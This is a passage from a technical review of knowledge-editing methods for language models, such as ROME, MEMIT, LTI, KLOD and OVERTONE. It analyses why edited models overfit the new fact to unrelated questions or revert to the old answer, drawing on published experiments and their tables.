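Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), needs no additional facts. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. LTI puts the new fact in the unedited model's prompt and trains the edited model to imitate the unedited one.

With ROME on GPT-J, the procedure is as follows:

1. The unedited model reads "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the editing prompt "Microsoft is founded by". LTI records its hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 and its probabilities for the next token.
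2. The model then reads the editing prompt alone, with a trial vector in place of the MLP's output at the subject's last token in layer 5, as in ordinary ROME.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the trial vector so that the second run resembles the first, while the target stays likely.
4. ROME's usual formula writes the final vector into the weights.

The third step minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

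L = λL_SRC + βL_ODC + αL_N

- The subject representation constraint, L_SRC, is the KL divergence between the hidden states at the subject's last token in the two runs. (The states first have to take the form of probability distributions.) It should leave later layers with a description of Microsoft like the one they would read if the fact were in the prompt.
- The output distribution constraint, L_ODC, is the KL divergence between the two runs' probabilities for the next token.
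- The new knowledge constraint, L_N, is the loss with which ROME already makes the target likely.

For ROME on GPT-J, λ and α are both 0.0625 and β is 0.0325. On GPT-2 XL the first constraint applies at layer 30. Moving it to other layers made little difference.

The table shows how LTI changes scores on EVOKE's subject-specificity questions, with the score without LTI before the arrow and the score with LTI after it. The last column gives the paraphrase score.

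| Model and editor | Target's probability (DP) | Correct answer's probability (CAP) | Correct answer beats target (EOS) | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 35.39 → 19.05 | 2.60 → 3.92 | 21.83 → 30.79 | 96.27 → 92.10 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 22.68 → 7.39 | 3.20 → 3.50 | 25.98 → 38.21 | 92.73 → 90.16 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 54.15 → 10.18 | 1.80 → 3.52 | 6.77 → 28.38 | 99.27 → 96.27 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 33.45 → 19.96 | 2.90 → 4.18 | 17.69 → 29.91 | 95.23 → 91.03 |
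| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 21.82 → 14.30 | 15.23 → 18.65 | 45.63 → 57.42 | 93.60 → 89.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 39.09 → 9.06 | 8.93 → 10.86 | 23.36 → 47.60 | 96.80 → 91.71 |

LTI helps in every row, but it lowers paraphrase scores by 2.6 to 5.1 points. Its largest effect is on the target's probability, which falls by four fifths for ROME on GPT-J. EOS recovers much less, regaining between 14 and 33 percent of its loss from editing across the six rows. For ROME on GPT-J, the correct answer is now more probable than the target on 130 of the 458 questions, about a third as many as before any edit.

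On multi-hop questions the gain in EOS is larger, from 34.91 to 69.83 for ROME on GPT-J, entirely because the target became less probable. The correct answer's average probability fell slightly, from 17.96 to 17.17 percent, and also fell in the other five comparisons. LTI therefore makes the model less likely to answer "Steve Jobs" but no more likely to name the right college. It also lets the old answer regain some probability. On the earlier question about Bhamdoun, though, both LTI versions answered "Lisbon".

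#### Which loss does the work

Zhang and colleagues tested ROME with LTI after removing each constraint in turn. Without the output constraint, it performed about as badly as ordinary ROME. Without the subject constraint, it still improved on ordinary ROME, but by less than the full method did.

The subject constraint did almost nothing on its own, which doesn't fit well with the idea that LTI teaches the model to recall the new fact in the normal way. The constraint should matter most for other questions about Microsoft, since those questions share the hidden state at "Microsoft". Zhang and colleagues suggest that without the output constraint, the pressure to maximise the target's probability overwhelms the subject constraint.

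That suggestion leads to a simpler explanation of LTI's success, which is that LTI may work partly by writing a weaker edit. Ordinary ROME lowers its loss by pushing the target's probability as close to 1 as it can. LTI's output constraint pulls that probability towards the value the unedited model gives after reading the fact, which may be well below 1. Consistent with this explanation, Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT with a lower learning rate beats MEMIT with LTI on Llama-3.1-8B.

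LTI is also an unusual test of the one-prompt account, because both of its constraints apply only to the editing prompt and it adds no example with a different answer. In Ye and colleagues' terms, it leaves the other prompts as undetermined as before and changes only which solution the search tends to find. It still beat ROME trained with true facts about the subject on all four overfit scores, so adding examples is evidently not the only way to reduce overfitting.

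#### Better teachers and longer texts

The method depends on a teacher model that answers consistently with the new fact. Zhang and colleagues warn that LTI may fail with models whose existing knowledge is hard to override. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. They made unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answer with the new fact, then let it continue. The tests included prompts that mentioned both the old answer and the new one. The model then contradicted the new fact 95.6 percent of the time. The rate fell to 6.6 percent when the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement under which workers dismantled the Eiffel Tower and moved it to Rome.

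Their editor, CODE, gives such a story to the unedited teacher but not to the student. The student first trains on the teacher's most useful lines of reasoning. It then writes its own answers, and at each token the training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. LTI's output constraint covers only the editing prompt. Models edited with CODE answered up to 83.5 percent of multi-hop questions correctly. The main measures don't include the subject's other facts, so they can't show whether CODE prevents subject overfitting.

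A similar shortcut appears when the edit is a whole passage instead of a single fact. An edited model may recite the passage when given the original query but fail a direct question about one fact in it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) attributes this to training on each sentence with the earlier sentences as context, so the model learns to produce a fact only as a continuation of that text. The proposed remedy, COIN, penalises any difference between the model's predictions given the full passage and its predictions given only a short stretch of it.

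*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) adds a reason why ordinary training doesn't fix the problem. Even before any update, the loss is lower for facts later in the passage, although all the facts are new to the model. The earlier sentences make the later facts easy to guess, which leaves less error for training to correct. Here, too, the model fits the training text without learning the fact in a form it can use to answer other questions.

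### Do edits work like adversarial attacks?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the shortcut claim in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They compare editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon by adding noise too faint for a person to see. The noise exploits a quirk of the network and has nothing to do with gibbons. Editing also aims to steer the output to a chosen target with as small a change as possible, and its objective doesn't require the change to involve the meaning of the sentence. They conclude that the apparent success of the whole field may be illusory.

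They tested nine editors, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET and MEMIT with LTI, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each test, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

#### Negated questions

One test adds "not" to the edit, the question or both. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, a model that has learned the fact should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". If the edit is instead "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the model should not name English as her mother tongue.

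These are the percentages of MEMIT's edits to Llama-3 after which the model produced exactly the edit target. Lower is better in the second and fourth columns of figures.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
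| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

Results were similar for the other editors. After an ordinary edit with any of the nine, the model answered negated questions with the target 67 to 77 percent of the time on Multi-CounterFact and 83 to 89 percent on ZsRE. LTI made little difference, lowering MEMIT's figure on Multi-CounterFact only from 69.4 to 66.9 percent.

Wiki-Counterfact is a large exception. The nine editors gave the target on only 4 to 8 percent of its negated questions, although the same edits worked on 65 to 78 percent of ordinary ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues write that every editor collapses on every dataset, and that unwanted answers are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact. Their own figures show that the first claim is too strong and that the opposite of the second is true. After MEMIT's edits on that dataset, the target was still more probable than the old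 answer on 80.3 percent of negated questions, even though the models seldom wrote it.

More seriously, there are no results for the unedited models. If unedited Llama-3 already completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it ignores the "not", and the edit has only replaced French with English. Or it might answer "English" before the edit, which would be correct because her mother tongue was French. Either behavior would raise the scores for reasons unrelated to editing.

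*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) provides independent evidence that models handle negation badly. It reports that unedited models wrongly judge negated text to contain false statements. Using AlphaEdit to write 1,000 negated facts into the models slightly improved their performance on negated examples, but the underlying problem remained.

The shared key also explains much of the pattern. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", the negation comes after the subject, so it can't change the key. A prompt that puts the negation first, such as "It is not true that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", would let the key change and could help distinguish the two explanations.

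#### True or false

The second test gives the model a full statement without negation, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asks for a one-word answer, "True" or "False". Liu, Xu and colleagues reason that a model that has learned the fact should answer "True", but one that has only learned to say "English" may not.

On Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT's edits to Llama-3 succeeded 98.2 percent of the time when tested by completion, but the edited model labeled only 64.6 percent of the new statements true. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 93.4 and 37.3 percent. With AlphaEdit, the share labeled true was higher for Llama-3, at 76.5 percent, and slightly lower for Qwen2.5, at 31.2 percent.

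A few results show the opposite pattern. EMMET, a variant of MEMIT, scored 38.2 percent by completion on MQuAKE with Qwen2.5 but 74.1 percent on the true-or-false questions. The scoring is also somewhat biased against the editors, because it leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but keeps those that changed from true to false.

This is still better evidence for the prompt-to-answer account than the negated questions are. The verdict contains none of the target's words, so a link from "Darrieux" to "English" can't produce it. But the test lacks a comparison with facts the model learned in ordinary training. A model may complete such a fact correctly and still misjudge it, particularly when told to act as a strict fact-checker. Liu, Xu and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that completing a fact and judging it are about equally hard.

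#### How far the comparison holds

There seems to be no direct published reply to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, but some other experiments support its claim. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the term "surface compliance" for edits that reproduce the target on benchmarks without overwriting the model's beliefs. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that edited opinions carry over especially badly to negated questions and to multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, three forms of fine-tuning scored below 10 percent with Llama-3.1, so the weakness also affects editors that don't write at the subject.

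Other results don't fit the comparison with meaningless noise. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT survive most rewordings of the prompt and make the correct new answers to multi-hop questions more probable. Even some mistakes follow the meaning of the new fact, as when a model edited to say that Messi speaks Chinese places him at a Chinese football club. In Ye and colleagues' chat tests, edited models often reason correctly from the new fact, which comes closest to rebutting the shortcut explanation.

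## Fourth explanation: the edit is written too strongly

An edit passes the usual tests once the model assigns "Steve Jobs" a higher probability than "Bill Gates", but editing methods rarely stop training at that point. Their main loss, −log P(o*), keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, so training keeps favoring a stronger edit long after the answer has changed. According to this explanation, much of the overfitting comes from making the edit stronger than it needs to be to change the answer.

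An invented example shows how a surplus could spread. Suppose an unedited model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 0.1 percent after both "Microsoft is founded by" and "Microsoft is headquartered in". In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), that is −6.9. Suppose also that the edit raises the log-odds on the headquarters question by half as much as on the founder question:

| Target's probability, founder question | Rise in log-odds, founder question | Rise in log-odds, headquarters question | Target's probability, headquarters question |
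|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1 | 4.6 | 9% |
| 99% | 11.5 | 5.8 | 24% |
| 99.9% | 13.8 | 6.9 | 50% |

Going from 90 to 99.9 percent makes little difference to the edit itself, but here it makes the wrong answer more than five times as likely.

### A learning rate passed from editor to editor

ROME and MEMIT search for the subject's new vector by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, which sets the size of each step. If the change grows longer than a fixed multiple of the original vector's length, the editor scales it back to that limit, which is called clamping. Ye and colleagues point out that many later editors, including PMET and AlphaEdit, adopted the same settings. There was little reason to question them, because the loss still converges and the edits finish quickly.

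They compared the vectors that MEMIT found for 1,031 EVOKE edits to Llama-3.1-8B with the unedited model's vectors at the same positions. Without clamping, the high learning rate produced extremely long vectors. Clamping shortened them, but they were still well outside the normal range. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 brought them within that range.

Clamping leaves so much excess because the limit is loose. In these experiments, the change could be up to four times as long as the original vector. If the original has length 10 and the change has length 40 at right angles to it, the new vector has a length of about 41, and the original accounts for only 6 percent of its squared length. Later layers rescale the vector to a standard size before they use it, so the original information about Microsoft would make up only a small part of their input. Ye and colleagues don't make this argument,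 but it would explain why an oversized vector harms the model's answers to other questions about the same subject.

They then ran EVOKE on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary MEMIT, MEMIT at the lower rate, and MEMIT with LTI, Zhang and colleagues' own remedy. The low-rate version beat LTI on efficacy and all four overfit tasks, the only scores they plotted.

That is a striking result for such a small change, but it comes from one comparison on one model, and the learning rate wasn't the only difference. The low-rate version could take up to 100 steps, while the others could take up to 25. With Adam, the optimiser these editors use, a step moves each component of the vector by roughly the learning rate at most. The ordinary search can therefore move a component by about 12.5 in total, and the slower one by only about 1, despite its extra steps. So the lower rate also tightly limits the size of the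 change, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the step size matters apart from that limit.

The plotted scores also leave out paraphrases. A weaker edit might carry over less well to new wording, and efficacy wouldn't measure this because it uses the editing prompt itself. The comparison wasn't quite even either, because LTI kept the rate of 0.5. Running LTI at the lower rate would show whether the two remedies together reduce overfitting more than either does alone.

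Other results suggest that the excessive size of the change is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues limited MEMIT's change on GPT-2 XL to 1.25 times the original length instead of four times, and the edited model still preferred the new answer on about three quarters of questions about the same subject. On GPT-J, Wang and colleagues got a better balance from restraining attention than from lowering ROME's learning rate. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that simply strengthening MEMIT's penalty on the size of the change hurts performance, though they didn't test other facts about the edited subject.

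The settings may also distort comparisons between models. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still predicted 80 percent of the new answers' tokens correctly, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted none. The paper attributes the gap to the model, although the published configurations it used also differ. The rate was 0.1 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen, and the limit was 0.75 for Llama and 4 for Qwen. Qwen's stronger settings could have contributed to its collapse.

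### Limits on the size of the weight change

Fine-tuning offers a more direct test, because FT-L has an explicit limit on how far any single weight can move. Zhang and colleagues varied that limit on EVOKE. Loosening it improved efficacy and paraphrase scores but made the overfitting worse, and by the time the paraphrase score was satisfactory, the overfitting was severe. (Their text calls this a rise in EOS, the same reversal as in their description of the metric.)

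Their main results confirm the direction. Plain fine-tuning has no limit at all, so it serves as the loose end of the scale:

| Model | Editor | Paraphrase | Same subject: correct answer beats target | Other subject: correct answer beats target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.79 | 85.59 | 79.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 45.64 | 77.07 | 70.12 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT | 85.94 | 51.31 | 40.81 |
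| Llama-2-7B | Unedited | 15.08 | 97.38 | 82.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | FT-L | 21.53 | 95.20 | 81.08 |
| Llama-2-7B | FT | 92.48 | 46.07 | 18.83 |

On Llama-2-7B, FT-L protects other facts almost perfectly, but it raises the paraphrase score by only about six points. As on GPT-J, the limit seems to protect other facts mostly by preventing the edit from taking effect.

Zhang and colleagues also spread MEMIT's change over different numbers of layers in GPT-J. With more layers, the model overfit less and had slightly lower paraphrase scores. They attribute the reduced overfitting to the spreading, but they kept the product of the number of layers and the clamping limit constant, so doubling the layers also halved the limit. The improvement may have come from the tighter limit instead.

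### Some tokens overfit before others

If the problem is that the edit is written too strongly, training should help at first and then do harm. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, observed this pattern in Llama-2-7B. They edited the model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, and measured the loss on correct answers after each step. The loss kept falling on rephrased questions, but on questions that require reasoning from the new fact it fell at first, then rose, and ended well above its starting point.

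They trace the damage to some tokens of an answer being easier to learn than others. If an edit names Donald Trump as president, the model has to learn "Donald", but it can already predict "Trump" once it has seen "Donald". Ordinary training pushes both towards a probability of 1, so "Trump" becomes far too probable while the model is still learning "Donald".

Their remedy, OVERTONE, gives each token its own, more modest goal:

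goal = λ · (the answer token alone) + (1 − λ) · (the model's current prediction)

Before mixing, OVERTONE removes unlikely tokens from the current prediction. Suppose the model gives "Jobs" a probability of 0.6 and "Gates" 0.3, and OVERTONE filters out every other token. The filtered probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33. With λ at 0.1, the goal becomes 0.7 for "Jobs" and 0.3 for "Gates", instead of the 1 and 0 used in ordinary training. If the answer token isn't the most likely one in the mixture, as often happens early in training, OVERTONE uses the ordinary goal. Training on a token stops once the KL divergence between its goal and the model's prediction falls below a small threshold.

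These are the percentages for single LoRA edits to Llama-2-7B on zsRE:

| Training | Rephrased questions | Reasoning questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| Softer goal, no stopping | 99.8 | 26.6 | 41.1 |
| OVERTONE | 94.3 | 61.2 | 87.2 |

Nearly all of the gain disappears without the stopping rule, which is good evidence that training past the point of success causes much of the damage, at least with LoRA, which had the most room to improve. FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer, gained less than three points on the same reasoning questions, and the side-memory editor WISE lost a fraction of a point.

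Liu, Dong and colleagues don't report errors about the edited subject separately. Their nearest measure is locality on WikiData-counterfact, a dataset from Cohen and colleagues' work. Cohen and colleagues' tests of unchanged facts concern the edited subject, so these locality questions probably do too. OVERTONE raised LoRA's locality score on Llama-2-7B from 10.0 to 57.9 percent and FT-M's from 54.9 to 75.3 percent. This suggests that gentler training preserves more of what the model knows about the subject, but it doesn't show how often the remaining wrong answers were the edit target.

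### Stopping at 85 percent and holding the other answers steady

Jeong and colleagues set an explicit ceiling. Their editor, KLOD, stops raising the target once its probability reaches 85 percent, and tries to keep the rest of the model's predictions as they were. It minimises

L = L_target + 0.6 · L_others + 1.2 · L_prompt

- L_target = max(0, log(0.85/0.15) − log(p/(1 − p))), where p is the probability of the target token. This is positive while p is below 0.85 and zero from there on. For longer answers, KLOD applies it to each token separately and takes the average.
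- L_others removes the target token from the predictions, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and measures the KL divergence between the original and edited versions.
- L_prompt is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at earlier positions, inside the editing prompt.

Suppose an unedited model gives "Gates" a probability of 0.8 and "Allen" 0.2. KLOD's target is 0.85 for "Jobs", 0.12 for "Gates" and 0.03 for "Allen", which keeps the ratio of "Gates" to "Allen" at four to one. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of "Jobs", so if that probability is the same, the loss is just as low when "Allen" becomes likelier than "Gates" or an unrelated word becomes likelier than both.

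They tested KLOD by fine-tuning one MLP matrix on 3,000 edits, trained together in mixed batches. The closest existing method, LocFT-BF, does the same with the ordinary loss. Generalisation in the table is accuracy on rephrased prompts, and locality is how often the edited model's top prediction on other prompts matches the unedited model's. The results are for CounterFact:

| Model | Editor | Generalisation | Locality |
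|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LocFT-BF | 55.83 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | OVERTONE | 58.12 | 1.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | KLOD | 47.37 | 44.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LocFT-BF | 55.20 | 8.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OVERTONE | 51.13 | 7.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KLOD | 68.10 | 29.45 |

All three predicted the new answer on more than 99 percent of editing prompts. On Llama-3, KLOD lowers generalisation by about eight points but greatly improves locality, and on Qwen2.5 it improves both. Even so, more than half of the top predictions on other prompts changed. The locality gain would also look smaller against the whole field than it does against 1.87 percent, because AlphaEdit kept 15.80 percent on Llama-3, though fewer of its edits succeeded.

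The ceiling did little by itself. Jeong and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately on Llama-3:

| Training | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 55.83 | 1.87 |
| Ceiling only | 61.73 | 2.02 |
| Ordinary loss, other answers steady | 54.42 | 26.77 |
| Ceiling, other answers steady | 52.05 | 41.30 |
| Full KLOD | 47.37 | 44.75 |

This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the damage comes only from making the target too probable. Most of the benefit comes from controlling what happens to the other answers. The ceiling helps only when combined with that control, and then it adds about 15 points. With the control in place, raising the ceiling from 85 percent to almost 100 increases generalisation to 62.35 and reduces locality to 19.48. Both scores are still better than those from the ordinary loss.

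These results are harder to reconcile with OVERTONE's, in which the stopping rule was essential. One difference is scale. After a single edit reaches its goal, the weights stop changing, but in a batch of 3,000, weight changes made for other facts can still affect one that has reached its goal. Scale can't fully explain the conflict, since Liu, Dong and colleagues found that OVERTONE's advantage usually grew over sequences of 10 and 100 edits. Jeong and colleagues also wrote their own version of OVERTONE, because no official code existed, and they didn't tune it.

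#### Does KLOD prevent subject overfitting?

Jeong and colleagues describe their locality prompts as unrelated to the edit. In CounterFact, these are the usual neighbourhood prompts, which share the edit's relation but not its subject. In zsRE, they test random facts, and KLOD raised locality on them from 51.24 to 86.47 percent with Llama-3. Neither dataset tests other facts about the subject, so KLOD's results concern relation overfitting and general damage.

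With the ceiling alone, 98 percent of the top predictions on CounterFact's locality prompts changed, but only 19 percent switched to a word from the edit target, so much of that damage isn't overfitting to the target. Full KLOD reduced those switches to 12 percent. On zsRE, the rate was 0.1 percent or less under either version, as we would expect if the target wrongly appears mainly in answers to questions that share a subject or relation with the edit.

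KLOD might still help with other questions about Microsoft, since L_prompt discourages the model from predicting "Steve" right after "Microsoft". But KLOD's two preservation terms apply only to the words of the editing prompt, so neither directly limits what the model predicts after "Microsoft is headquartered in". Evaluating KLOD on EVOKE's subject-specificity questions would provide the missing test of whether it helps.

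## Whether the same fault makes edited models return to the old answer

An edited model can also fail in the opposite way, by returning to the old answer when the prompt is reworded or context is added. This is called reversion. Xie and colleagues used ROME to change Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of the same prompt, it answered "Joe Biden" again.

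One view is that both failures come from tying the edit to surface cues. If training links "Steve Jobs" to the wording of one prompt, the model may give that name in answer to a different question with similar wording, and may fail to give it when the original question is rephrased. Both failures would be expected if edits work through hidden shortcuts, as Liu, Xu and colleagues claim. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* reports that when a model can't recall a fact from an edited passage, putting the preceding text back in the prompt often restores it. This fits the view, since the fact is in the weights but the model needs the right cue to recall it.

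*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* describes the same dependence on context as closer to underfitting, meaning the model hasn't learned the fact well enough. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) also treats the failures as separate. It measures failed edits with efficacy and paraphrase scores, and edits that spread too far with a neighbourhood score. The two failures could also be linked by a trade-off, in which strengthening an edit makes the model less likely to return to the old answer but spreads the new one further.

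### Does less overfitting mean more reversion?

Some of the best evidence for a trade-off comes from LTI, Zhang and colleagues' remedy for overfitting, which trains the edited model to imitate an unedited one that has the new fact in its prompt. These are their percentages for GPT-J on multi-hop questions:

| Editor | Edit target (DP) | Old answer (OAP) | Correct new answer (CAP) | New answer beats old (AMS) |
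|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.27 | 12.61 | 5.20 | 30.66 |
| ROME | 41.03 | 3.65 | 17.96 | 80.92 |
| ROME with LTI | 11.12 | 6.43 | 17.17 | 77.43 |
| MEMIT | 25.80 | 5.82 | 18.49 | 75.67 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 16.35 | 7.17 | 17.01 | 70.31 |

The old answer here is the one that was correct for the whole question before the edit, such as Harvard, not "Bill Gates", for the college that Microsoft's founder attended. LTI makes the edit target much less likely but restores about 31 percent of the probability the old answer lost under ROME and 20 percent under MEMIT. The pattern is the same in GPT-2 XL, where AMS falls by 4.8 points for ROME and 3.0 for MEMIT.

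Some of this could happen simply because probability taken from "Steve Jobs" must go to other answers. But if those answers had shared it in proportion to their existing probabilities, the correct new answer would have gained too, and it lost a little. LTI therefore seems to weaken the edit itself as well as its spread to other questions. The lower paraphrase scores with LTI are more direct evidence of this, because a paraphrase fails in EVOKE when the old object is at least as likely as the new one.

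The effect is modest, though, and a simple trade-off can't explain MEND's results. On GPT-J, MEND combines a low paraphrase score (54.17 percent) with heavy subject overfitting (an EOS of 33.84). In Ye and colleagues' rerun on Llama-3.1-8B, MEND failed on 22 percent of paraphrases and preferred the target on 60 percent of questions about other subjects, compared with under 1 percent and 16 percent for ROME. So one editor can be worse than another in both respects, even if making a given editor stronger or weaker reduces one fault and increases the other.

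These averages also don't show whether both faults affect the same edit. MEND might instead fail to write some facts and write others too broadly. EVOKE can't distinguish these two possibilities, because its paraphrases and its questions about the same subject probably come from different edits.

### How far an edited value can move

Liu, Si and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why an edit fails when someone rewords the question. They studied several edits made at once to one subject using MEMIT-Merge, which stores a single value for all of them, and defined two lengths.

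The tolerance radius R is the largest random change to the edited value v* that the model can absorb while still giving the new answer to the original prompt:

R = max { ρ : success rate with v* + ξ stays above 0.9 }

Here ξ is a random vector of length ρ. They increased ρ in small steps, with ten trials at each step, for 200 samples.

The activation deviation D is the change in what the edit contributes when the wording changes:

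D = ‖ΔW k̃ − ΔW k₀‖

ΔW is the weight change, k₀ is the subject's key in the original statement, and k̃ is its key in a question or instruction. Their hypothesis is that the edit survives if D is no larger than R. These are the averages:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| R, single edit | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| R, joint edits to one subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| D, using the covariance matrix C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
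| D, using the identity matrix instead | 17.4 | 2.2 |

A single edit to Qwen2.5 easily tolerates a deviation of 26.1, but joint edits don't. Their shared value has to produce a different answer for each relation, and the gradients for different relations are nearly orthogonal. We can picture each fact as allowing a broad band of values, with only a small region where all the bands overlap.

Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, can magnify a small change in the key. For example, if rewording changes a key by (0.1, 0.02) and the variances in those directions are 1 and 0.01, multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the change into (0.1, 2). Liu, Si and colleagues call this the covariance trap.

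Their algebra for it doesn't work. It assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, where the columns of K are the edited keys and δ is the change in the key. But the edit acts on δ only through that product, so the assumption would make D almost zero instead of large. The measured fall from 26.1 to 17.4 is better evidence that C contributes to the problem.

On Llama-3.1, replacing C still leaves D above R. Their editor, RoSE, therefore also trains on several phrasings of each fact, which widens R. On Qwen2.5, R stayed above 27 with two to ten phrasings. Removing either part of RoSE lowered its scores, though both reduced versions still beat MEMIT-Merge.

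RoSE's gains on instructions hold across models. On Llama-3.1, its success rate was 87.3 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for MEMIT-Merge. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the rates were 83.2 and 75.4 percent. The two editors were almost equal on the original statements with the smaller Qwen2.5, at 98.9 and 99.2 percent, so RoSE mainly helps edits work when the wording changes. It does less well on facts from long conversations, where it raised the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) on Llama-3.1 from 14.4 to 24.5.

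The condition D ≤ R is only a rough boundary. MEMIT-Merge answered about three quarters of the instructions correctly even though its average D exceeded its average R. R also measures tolerance to changes in random directions, while rewording shifts the value in particular directions, and shifts of the same length can do different amounts of harm depending on their direction.

#### Does wide tolerance also cause overfitting?

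Liu, Si and colleagues suggest that single edits survive rewording because the model tends to give the new answer whenever the subject appears. If so, the wide tolerance that protects an edit from reversion would also explain subject overfitting. This is an inference, because they didn't measure how often the model gives the new answer to questions about the subject's other facts. R applies only to the editing prompt, so a value could tolerate large changes on that prompt while still letting the model answer "Redmond" when asked about Microsoft's headquarters.

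The geometry also explains the loss of the new answer better than the return of the old one. In their example, an edit changes the location of Nigeria's Imo State to Merthyr Tydfil in Wales. When asked where Imo State is, the model edited with MEMIT-Merge answered "Poland", which is neither the old answer nor the new one.

The same editors can also wrongly change a model's answers about similar subjects. After MEMIT-Merge or RoSE edited a model to name Elon Musk as the person who released the iPhone 16, the model also connected the iPhone 11 with Musk. The keys for such similar products can have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, far higher than is usual for different subjects.

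### When the prompt names the old answer

Xie and colleagues tested reversion directly, which they call "superficial editing". They put one of three texts before the editing prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question like the one about Biden. They selected cases that showed the fault, so their rates don't measure how common reversion is in general.

The comparison between editors is more useful. These are the percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the added text repeated the old answer:

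| Editor | Locality | Returned to the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 44.5 | 30.7 |
| MEND | 51.3 | 34.5 |
| ROME | 84.8 | 61.7 |
| MEMIT | 87.2 | 40.2 |
| PMET | 91.9 | 66.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 92.2 | 68.2 |

Editors that did less damage to other facts mostly had higher reversion rates, as a trade-off would predict, although MEMIT had a much lower rate than ROME at similar locality. With Wikipedia summaries, the rates again varied widely, from 35.2 percent for MEND to 72.5 percent for AlphaEdit. With questions, every editor fell between 29 and 41 percent. The evidence for a trade-off is suggestive, but it comes from a few editors and selected cases.

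To find where the old answer came from, they ran each edited model with and without the added text. They then copied the hidden state at one token from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying states from early layers at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely. Copying states from later layers at the end of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

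The added text seems to weaken the new answer at the subject without restoring the old one there, because the old answer still ranked lower in those early layers. It gained the lead further on, where certain attention heads brought it to the last token. Switching off the most prominent heads gave these average probabilities:

| Model and editor | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
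| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 56.9 → 37.4 | 15.7 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |

The heads clearly contribute to reversion, but without them the old answer was still ahead on average. Xie and colleagues also split each head's output into separate directions and picked a small group that most favoured the old answer. In one head of Llama-3's layer 31, this group pointed to the old answer in 73.5 percent of cases and to the new one in 1.5 percent, a gap that is less surprising given how the directions were chosen.

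They conclude that the heads still encode the original knowledge. But the added text contains the old answer, so the heads may be copying a name from the prompt instead of recalling a fact that survived the edit. Prompts that suggest the old answer without naming it would help distinguish between these explanations.

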